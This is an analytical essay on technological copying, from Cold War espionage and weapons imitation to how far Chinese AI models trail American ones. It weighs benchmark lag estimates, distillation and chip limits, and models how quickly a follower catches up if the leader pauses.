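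In November 1986 the head of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered samples and manufacturing technology between May and September 1988. By then Japanese companies had been selling such chips for about two years, and East Germany never mass-produced its own. The historian Kristie Macrakis, cited in an article that OODA Loop reposted, argues that East German espionage stalled when it turned to advanced computing.

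The study also found that espionage displaced open research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The economists use patents to measure research because no consistent spending figures exist. This measure probably overstates the loss, because a company can hardly patent a process it has stolen, so its patents may fall even if its engineers do as much work as before. In the working paper's simulation, the research East Germany gave up because of espionage offsets roughly a quarter of what the spies contributed. In the same article, Meyersson describes espionage as "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

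The economists compare a benefit of around 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark in 1988 with an annual operating budget for East German foreign intelligence of some 31 million marks, counting East and West German currency together. The budget leaves out what factories and institutes spent on turning stolen documents into products, which was nearly the whole expense for the memory chip, so the return was smaller than these figures suggest. There was no sign that the spying harmed West German growth. But the two economies hardly competed for customers, so we can infer little from this about rivals who sell in the same markets or might fight each other.

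### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that cases from before the Second World War give a misleading picture of the present. Many scholars of international relations assume that a latecomer benefits from what the economist Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness, because it can use the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. Gilli and Gilli say this works only if the skills and equipment needed to use foreign know-how are fairly easy to acquire and the know-how spreads before the weapon is out of date. They think both conditions held around 1900 but neither holds for the most advanced weapons now.

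They attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 used 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

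Civilian industry therefore helps less than it used to. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce, then a car maker, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. In the 1930s, Germany went from having almost no aircraft industry to having one of the world's leading ones in three years. Japan in the 1980s and 1990s led in civilian high technology and had decades of experience building weapons with the Americans, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, then found that its own milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

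Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit. An engineer with thirty years' experience may see at once that one design will be easier to manufacture than another but be unable to explain why, so there is no written explanation for a spy to steal. Arbel and Tokson rely on the same idea when they contrast stealth aircraft with AI models.

The two main case studies were chosen as hard tests of the theory. Germany matched the Dreadnought quickly despite unfavourable circumstances, while China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter even with the help of globalisation and cyber espionage. If access to information mattered most, the results should have been reversed.

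Gilli and Gilli also ask why states would innovate at all if imitation were easy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a long enough delay made even cheap copying a bad choice in the two-player game.

Robert Farley discussed the article in a series of columns. In *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property* (The Diplomat, 2019), he wrote that if the brothers were right, the advantage of moving first in military technology might be growing, when most scholars had thought it was shrinking. His main objection, in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), was that they had neglected the law. Export controls stop private firms and third countries from making sales they would otherwise make, intellectual property law protects industrial processes that a follower needs, and governments sign anti-proliferation treaties because technical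 difficulty alone doesn't prevent weapons from spreading. He also thought they had said too little about the arms trade, through which a state can buy a weapon it cannot make.

The objection matters because, if American export controls caused part of China's delay, the delay overstates how hard a stealth fighter is to copy. In the second part of The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the brothers respond mainly by discussing engineering. They point out that an engine with a failure probability of 0.1% is unacceptable in a fighter that has only one, and that China was behind in engines and aerospace software as well as in stealth. Its J-15 fighter, an older type, had also suffered from engine problems. This shows that the engineering was hard, but not how much faster China would have solved it with free access to foreign suppliers. The argument continued in *Correspondence*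 (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), in the journal that had published the original article. That article quotes Michael Horowitz among the scholars who think that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy.

USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* is 2014 testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. It attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better domestic manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some bought and some stolen. It says China was no longer held back by manufacturing but by applied research, except in a few fields such as missiles. Gilli and Gilli would expect manufacturing to hold a copier back for longer, but the two accounts agree that foreign technology was useful to China only in combination with skills it had developed at home.

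Events since 2019 have weakened the stronger version of the argument. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and China has since built hundreds of them, increasingly with Chinese engines. Analysts still disagree about whether it equals the F-22. Twelve years is four times as long as Germany needed for its first dreadnought, so copying does seem to have become slower, but it is still possible for a patient state with a large industry.

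### Why some copiers kept up

Within about 25 years, the Soviet Union copied an American atomic bomb, bomber and family of computers, under the same political system and a similar economy. The results differed mainly because the originals became obsolete at different speeds. An atomic bomb built to a 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949 and would be one today. The B-29 was close to the end of its useful life when its copy entered service. IBM replaced the System/360 after six years, but the Soviet Union took eight to copy it. A follower that takes longer to copy a product than the leader takes to replace it will always be at least one generation behind, even if its copies are exact.

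A copy's short useful life matters less if the copier learns something lasting by making it. Through the Tu-4 project, Tupolev's suppliers learned to make things they could not make before. East German engineers gained much less from the one-megabit chip, because each new generation of memory chips needed new production equipment that they could neither buy nor build.

Whether copying damages a state's own research seems to depend on what its researchers have to do with the copy. Kurchatov's physicists had to verify the American design while they continued working on a better one. Walker's shipbuilders took an idea from France but had to design the ship themselves. The engineers who built the Soviet versions of IBM machines had to reproduce IBM's design decisions exactly, or the borrowed programs would not run. Exact copying made sense for a state that wanted the software, but it gave the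 engineers little practice in creating their own designs.

Britain and Japan, which overtook the countries they copied, also had shipbuilding capacity, which no spy could have supplied. Britain had more of it than the country it was copying. Japan started with less and spent years building it up in its own dockyards while still buying ships abroad.

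## How far China trails the United States, and whether by choice

Whether Chinese laboratories could overtake American ones, as Japanese shipbuilders overtook the British, depends partly on how far behind they are and partly on whether they and their government are trying to lead. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

### The measurements

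To measure the lag, evaluators give many models the same tests, find the first American model that did about as well as a new Chinese one, and count the months between the two releases. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) scored 139. OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) scored 137 and the full o1 (December 2024) scored 143, so R1 was about four months behind.

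The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) makes a similar comparison in cyber security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight with closed models on cyber tasks, and Clark (2026) quotes its findings in *Import AI 465*. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the figures are AISI's. Barry bases *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on a cyber index from Epoch AI. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at the length of tasks a model can complete, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

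| Measured by | What it compares | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, many skills | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, many skills | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
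| AISI, quoted by Clark | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |

The two government institutes agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Both find that GLM-5.2 is about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released about four months earlier. CAISI rates V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5 overall, and AISI places it between GPT-5 and the somewhat newer Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks. Much of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates therefore comes from which Chinese model the evaluator tested.

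### Why the figures differ

Comparing open-weight with closed models leaves out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and includes American models with open weights. In 2026 this made little difference, because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models is shorter, probably because it covers a later period. AISI also found that the gap, which was between six and ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

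A lag in months can also understate the gap in scores. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points below the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes almost seven months to rise 8 points, which is longer than the four-month lag. One likely reason for the difference is that the frontier moves in jumps, so an open-weight model can match a four-month-old closed model when a much better one is already out. Neither figure measures how long catching up would take, which depends on how fast the follower improves.

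The choice of tests matters even more. On the results DeepSeek published for V4 Pro, the model was about level with American models two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests before it saw any results and kept some of the questions private, found a lag of eight months. Its method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and CAISI fits both to the results by assuming that

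chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^-(θ - δ)).

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale of model ability, and V4 Pro scored 800. Each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success on a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

That average covers large differences between tests. On a school mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they were 44% and 78%. A model can do well on a public test because its developer trained it on similar questions, which is harder to do when the questions are unpublished.

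This also makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). No fixed rule converts such percentages into months. When both models get nearly every question right, the gap is small even if the leader is far ahead on harder work.

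Developers in both countries choose tests on which their models do well. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, counts 35 tests in the results Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories buy training data for the tests they are behind on. The article accepts Z.ai's scores as genuine but says GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of things than the best American models. A fixed set of tests doesn't solve the problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure models from every period with the same tests, since each test belongs to the era that produced it.

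Another weakness of all the dated comparisons is that they mostly count from public releases. American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling access, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lag for this reason, as a personal estimate. Nobody outside the laboratories can check that figure, but public releases do seem to understate the lag. The public comparison is the relevant one for customers, but a government worried about what its rival's intelligence service can do with an unreleased model should add something to the public figure.

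### From Kimi K3 to the autumn of 2026

China's prospects of catching up looked best in July 2026, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated Kimi K3 as the possible end of a lead that American officials had put at six to 12 months. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into an index, ranked K3 third in the world. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks and far behind the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

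At the beginning of September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. By the middle of the month K3 had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which explains some of the wider gap.

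Tom's Hardware reports the November scores in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* and expects the lag to grow to nine months. It gives no source for that figure, and it presents Epoch AI's estimate for cyber skills as if it covered AI in general. Mozilla, by contrast, calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones, which would erase the gap in under a year. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data stop before the autumn releases. A lag is shortest on the day the follower releases a model, so China looked closer in July than it was on average.

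### What Beijing says it wants

The best evidence that the Chinese government is content to trail comes from its stated priorities. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). The AI Plus programme, which China's cabinet set out in August 2025, aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Its targets are more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

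A government with these aims loses little from a six-month lag. For example, a hospital that has not yet adopted AI gains nearly as much from a six-month-old model as from the newest one. In the two-player game, this means each month of delay does little harm, so copying is worthwhile even when it is fairly slow.

China's response to the Nvidia H20 suggests that Beijing does accept some lag on purpose. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weakened to satisfy the export rules, and within weeks Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it. They cited security risks, but the policy also protected the market for Chinese chips. A government that wanted above all to close the gap in models would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing chose slower progress now so that it would be less dependent later, which is different from choosing to rely on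 American discoveries.

Other official aims are hard to reconcile with the idea that China is content to be second. The 2017 national AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and AI Plus itself calls for stronger basic models as well as wider use. Mahmood, who regards copying as a Chinese campaign, also writes that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030. If he is right about that ambition, Beijing sees copying as a way to keep up until it can lead.

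### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan. In April 2026 the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. Chinese companies could be spending less because they hope to save money by waiting, or because they have little income and aren't allowed to buy the best chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Mahmood cites an estimate that everyone in China together owns a fifth as much AI compute as Google.

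The companies' response to the shortage is more revealing than how much they spend. They rent American chips in other Asian countries, and Chan thinks smuggled chips have helped them too. When Washington tightened the rules on renting in the autumn of 2026, Z.ai reportedly postponed its next models. A company content with second place would have little reason to go to such trouble for more compute. Microsoft began to behave similarly once its contract with OpenAI allowed it to try to lead.

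Chinese executives mostly describe the lag as imposed on them. In the 2024 interview in which he criticised free-riding, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Two years later he complained to investors about the supply of Huawei's chips. At the January 2026 meeting in Beijing where Lin Junyang complained about compute, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening despite the success of China's open models. Executives have an incentive to complain about chips, because a shortage excuses poor results and may bring state help. But Tang was playing down his own company's success a few days after it sold shares to the public, which was against its interest.

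The Chinese government is also trying to remove the constraint. Chan compares its chip programme to the Manhattan Project, and says that Chinese chipmakers had 41% of the domestic market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. American export controls did much to start this effort, so it is partly a defence against being cut off. But the programme is very expensive, which suggests that China does not intend to stay in second place permanently.

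### Original work

Chinese laboratories do more research of their own than they would need just to understand and copy others' work. Moonshot has a memory-saving design for long inputs, and DeepSeek has developed a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to what came before. DeepSeek's version, which Z.ai later adopted, needs less computing because it looks at only a selection of the earlier text.

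Chan says that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency largely out of necessity. That explains why so much of their original work is about getting more from fewer chips, a problem that American companies with plenty of chips have less reason to solve. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations still far outnumber Chinese ones, and that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to discover new methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

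Liang complained in 2024 about a lack of ambition. He said people spoke of a gap of one or two years between Chinese and American AI, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation, and that China would always follow unless this changed. He headed a company that prided itself on research, so he had a reason to present his competitors as imitators. Still, his remarks are evidence that at least some Chinese companies were following by habit when they could have tried something else.

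### Does a steady lag show copying?

Mahmood argues that the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months since early 2025, and that a repeated cycle of distilling American models and releasing the results explains this pattern better than independent innovation does. He thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation.

The lag has been less steady than he suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index in July 2025. Three later Chinese flagships scored no higher: Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (September), Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November) and DeepSeek's V3.2 (December). Meanwhile, American models rose from 147 (Grok 4, July) to 154 (Gemini 3 Pro, November). The scores are uncertain by a couple of points or more, but that is too little to explain why American models gained seven points and Chinese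 models gained none.

Even a perfectly steady lag would not require copying. Suppose that each side's effective compute, meaning its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows G-fold a year, and that the leader always has r times as much as the follower. If ability depends only on effective compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = ln r ÷ ln G.

The lag stays the same as long as r and G do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk cites, uses a ratio of 16 to estimate a lag of about 13 months, which implies that G is about 13. On these assumptions, the lag would stay at just over a year even if neither country learned anything from the other.

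Mahmood's argument would be stronger if it relied on how short the lag is. The lag is about half of what the difference in compute predicts, so something has helped Chinese laboratories keep up. The think tank credits distillation. But the predicted lag depends on an uncertain relation between compute and ability, and anything else that helps a follower would also shorten the actual lag. In testimony, Chan named more efficient models, smuggled chips and rented compute alongside distillation.

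Ordinary trade can also keep a follower a few months behind. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A Chinese laboratory that bought it then would follow the Americans at a regular distance without distilling anything. Replication would have a similar effect, since a laboratory could learn from o1's success without access to its answers. By Epoch AI's figures, reasoning models have raised the frontier more than twice as fast as other models, so a laboratory that ignored o1 would soon have been much further behind.

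Microsoft, which says it does not distil anyone else's models, was also a few months behind the frontier in June 2026. A company can evidently get that close without distillation, at least if it has plenty of chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

If distillation determined how fast Chinese models improve, they should come closest to American ones in the skills that are easiest to copy from answers. A ChinaTalk article finds this pattern in programming, where Chinese models come closest and a customer sees every edit and test that the American model runs. But programming is also the easiest skill to improve by reinforcement learning, because software can score programs automatically. The evidence from cyber security is mixed. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at attacking software, presumably because American models refuse most such requests and leave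 little to copy. Yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the American frontier in cyber skills than overall.

A cleaner test of distillation's effect would cut off Chinese developers' access to American models' answers without changing their supply of chips. American laboratories have partly restricted those answers by hiding their models' reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If distillation mattered most, the lag should lengthen over the following two or three generations of Chinese models. But Washington restricted rented chips at about the same time, which could also lengthen the lag. By the formula, doubling the compute ratio to 32 would add about three months even if distillation did not change.

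Comparing Chinese laboratories with one another will be more useful. If distillation matters more than compute, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of collecting millions of its model's answers, should fall back further than ByteDance, whose model showed few traces of distillation in the January 2025 test. If all of them fall back in proportion to the chips they have lost, compute is the better explanation.

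### The advantage and the curse of coming late

Long before language models, Chinese economists disagreed about whether a country benefits from following others. In 1952 Gerschenkron described the advantage of backwardness in nineteenth-century Europe. A country that industrialised late could install the newest machinery at once, but it lacked much of what had helped Britain, such as private capital, and had to find substitutes. Large banks financed industry in Germany, and the state did so in Russia.

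Around 2000 Yang Xiaokai, a Chinese-born economist who taught in Australia, warned of a disadvantage of backwardness. He argued that latecomers can copy technology more easily than institutions, because new institutions threaten people in power. The quick growth that copied technology brings then removes the pressure to reform, so the country does well for some decades but gives up its chance of doing well in the long run. One of his examples was the late Qing dynasty, which bought Western ships and arms but left its system of government largely unchanged.

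Lin Yifu, an economist at Peking University and later chief economist of the World Bank, disagreed. He thought that a poor country should borrow technology, because borrowing is cheap and safe, and improve its institutions as it grows. In his view, most latecomers that failed did so because they forced the growth of industries that did not suit them, such as heavy industry in a country with little capital and plenty of labour. He doubted that constitutional reform had to come first, and pointed out that countries with liberal constitutions had not always grown quickly.

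Neither economist was writing about AI, but AI Plus is close to what Lin Yifu recommends. China has few advanced chips and a very large manufacturing industry, so it makes sense to base its general models partly on others' discoveries and concentrate on putting them into robots, cars and factories. Yang's argument would apply to research. If copying keeps a laboratory within six months of the frontier, its managers and the officials above them have less reason to pay for long projects that may fail, or to give researchers the freedom such projects need. The caution that Yao Shunyu described in Chinese research fits this argument, and the drop in patenting in East German industries that relied on espionage may be another example.

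DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed new methods, so copying has not stopped Chinese laboratories from inventing. But a shortage of chips forced most of those inventions, and Yang argues that successful copiers usually lack that kind of pressure. A better test of his argument would be whether a Chinese laboratory with enough compute opens a new line of research, as OpenAI did with o1. At the January meeting, Lin Junyang put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within three to five years at 20% at most, and he called that optimistic.

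## What happens to the follower if the leader slows

American officials who oppose slowing AI development say a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both remarks.

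Yet Bessent also said that month that the Chinese could never get ahead, because they distil American models. It is hard to hold both views. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American results, slowing the Americans slows them too, so they couldn't carry on at full speed and take the lead. The newsletter post *America First* points out this tension and asks whether the United States could slow the whole world's progress without a treaty.

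What happens to a follower when the leader slows depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying and how much from its own research. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another and keeps up with far less effort because the rider in front blocks the wind. If the front rider brakes, the one behind can still pass but has to face the wind.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

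Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this idea into a formula in November 2026. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a follower that improves in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a. Copying closes a fixed share δ of the gap in capability each month, so it helps a lot when the gap is wide and little when the gap is narrow. If G is the size of the gap, the follower's speed is

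a + δG.

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed. The quantity G + a/δ then falls at the constant rate δ, like a debt that someone pays off by a fixed percentage a month. The follower draws level when G reaches zero and only a/δ is left. By then the quantity has shrunk by a factor of 1 + u, where u = δG/a is the ratio of copying to own research on the day the leader stopped. This gives

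catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ.

The lag on that day is shorter than the catch-up time. A follower that has been keeping pace with the leader covers a distance of G in G ÷ (a + δG) months, which is the lag. Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If the leader stops producing anything new, a follower that is six months behind and copies nothing needs six months to catch up, so the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1. The more the follower copies, the higher the ratio, because it loses more of its speed as it runs out of work to copy.

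Gan assumes that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, and derives u from that. With a lag of six months, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Copying then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The same calculation gives very different shares for other lags.

| Lag | Catch-up time ÷ lag | u | Share of progress from copying | Share from own research |
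|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 15.8 | 94% | 6% |
| 6 months | 2 | 3.9 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% | 42% |

The follower only four months behind copies the most because the catch-up time is a year in every row. A follower that is so close and still needs a year must be very slow without help.

In the six-month case, with capability measured in months of the leader's earlier progress, the follower starts six units behind and advances one unit a month, 0.8 from copying and 0.2 from its own research. After the leader halts, the follower closes a little over four units of the gap in the first six months, then slows and takes another six months to close the rest.

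### Where the twelve months come from

Gan took the catch-up time and the range of lags from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published on 5 August 2026. The group estimates that the American lead is four to eight months. It notes that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives no calculation. The group put the proposals together in about a week and calls them less thought through than its earlier work. It also wants the United States to slow down, which is easier to argue for if the catch-up time is long.

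Gan's 80% is therefore not independent evidence of how much China copies. The AI Futures Project stretched a lead of about six months into a year because it believed that China copies a great deal, and Gan's formula converts that year back into a percentage. The share would be 58% if the group had guessed nine months and 94% if it had guessed 18. Gan says that the model implies the figure and that nobody has measured it.

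ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans closely. If the Americans stopped, Chinese laboratories would therefore need roughly 13 to 14 months to reach the same level without any help, or six to seven if copying let them keep up full speed until they caught up. A year is possible, but it is near the top of that range.

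The rate at which the gains from copying shrink is also an assumption. It seems reasonable for distillation, since a student model has little to learn from a teacher model it nearly equals. It fits OpenAI's o1 less well, because other laboratories learned at once that reasoning models worked and would have kept that knowledge even if OpenAI had halted.

Gan's full simulation also covers a future period, from the point where AI can do all of an AI company's programming to the point where it surpasses the best human experts in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the start of the period. Progress accelerates over the period, so the simulation's numbers differ slightly from the simple formula's. Copying closes 10.6% of the gap a month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

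### A leader that slows without stopping

Now let the leader keep moving at a steady speed ν. Each month the gap grows by ν and shrinks by a + δG, so it drifts toward a resting size of

(ν - a) ÷ δ.

If ν is at least as large as a, the resting size is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually passes the leader, unless the leader reaches its goal first. So to stay in front, the leader only needs to match the progress the follower would make without copying. That is 20% of the leader's earlier speed with a lag of six months, and 42% with a lag of eight months.

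A leader that meets this condition can still lose much of its room for manoeuvre. If it halves its speed in the six-month example, the lag shrinks only from six months to about four and a half, but the catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under seven. If the leader drops to a tenth of its earlier speed, it loses the lead after about 16 months.

In Gan's full simulation, the leader can cut its research compute much more deeply than its research speed. At full speed it puts half its compute into making models more capable, and it could reduce that share to 0.86% without losing the lead. The share can be this low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of capability, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. The leader can therefore reach 13% of its full speed with 1.7% of its original research compute. With a share of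 0.5%, it would fall behind after about 20 months.

The follower might not stay in front for long. In one of Gan's simulated cases, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower keeps advancing. The follower overtakes the leader after a year, but the leader still reaches the end of the period first, in month 39.6, because it keeps accumulating chips during the wait and the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. The follower still has the better models for about two years, and Gan does not work out what it could do with them.

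### A pause by both countries

If both countries stop, the gap between their models stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it shrinks because companies go on installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so with square-root returns, each side's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly restarts after two years would have four times the research capacity it had when the pause began.

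Copying is no faster than before because the gap is no wider. But the follower's own research, which limited its progress in the slow last stretch, is now four times as fast. Replacing a with 4a in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about five. The full simulation gives 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two.

This matters for a treaty because the catch-up time is also the time the leader has to notice a secret programme and restart its own. As it shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, which costs more. In Gan's worked example, the treaty stops being worthwhile for both governments after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the treaty would last 31.8 months. These dates depend on invented values for what each government wants, so they are a poor guide to how long a real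 treaty would last. But the reasoning holds for any pause that freezes models and lets chips accumulate. Limiting new chips as well would slow or stop the fall in catch-up time.

If the two countries are more alike, the leader starts with less time before the follower catches up. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader could draw level in 4.4 months without copying anything.

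### The case for slowing alone

The AI Futures Project would prefer an agreement with China but thinks the United States should not wait for one. It proposes that America slow down while it has a lead, then speed up again if China comes close. It expects this to provide an extra year or so, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

The group also expects a US slowdown to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms to steal. American companies can't yet protect their weights against a determined state, so a sprint to superhuman AI might give China the same capability almost at once. If the United States slowed down and used the time to improve security, it could have a larger lead when such systems arrive.

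Gan's simulation gives some evidence that a leader pausing alone for a year reduces risk almost as much as a joint pause. It estimates the chance that AI from either country causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. It starts from an illustrative AI Futures Project figure of 75% for one country developing at full speed. The chance is 80% when both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. A treaty makes more difference after that, because a leader acting alone cannot wait longer without losing its lead. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

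The levels are illustrative, and the large improvement from slowing alone depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both countries continue until they finish, a pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Slowing alone therefore protects the world from the follower's mistakes only if the leader can counter them after it finishes.

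*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. Parrack expects the speed of research to depend increasingly on chips as AI does more of the work, since chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. About a month later, ChinaTalk argued that limits on compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the one before, so laboratories that gave up half their chips would not lose half their capability. At the growth rate implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate of the lag, they would suffer a one-time loss of about three months.

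An older version of the argument concerned much milder measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates that rules requiring companies to publish safety policies, test their models and report dangers add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. Under such rules, a country that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as its rival's could still train one 9.8 times as large. This is persuasive about those rules, but halting development or cutting research compute by nine tenths is a different kind of policy.

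### What the follower could do by itself

All these calculations are sensitive to *a*, the follower's own research, which Gan may have set too low for China. The full simulation sets it equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. If America has 16 times China's compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates, China's compute is 6% of America's. With Parrack's ratio of nine, it is 11%.

With square-root returns, those shares would support research at 25% or 33% of American speed, not 13%. Gan also simulated stronger followers. A follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months, and one at 42% catches up in 7.6 months. Published estimates of compute therefore suggest a catch-up time of eight to nine months if Chinese laboratories use their chips as productively as American ones and devote as large a share of them to research. Lin Junyang has said that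 serving customers takes up most of China's compute, which suggests that the research share is currently smaller and that catching up would take longer.

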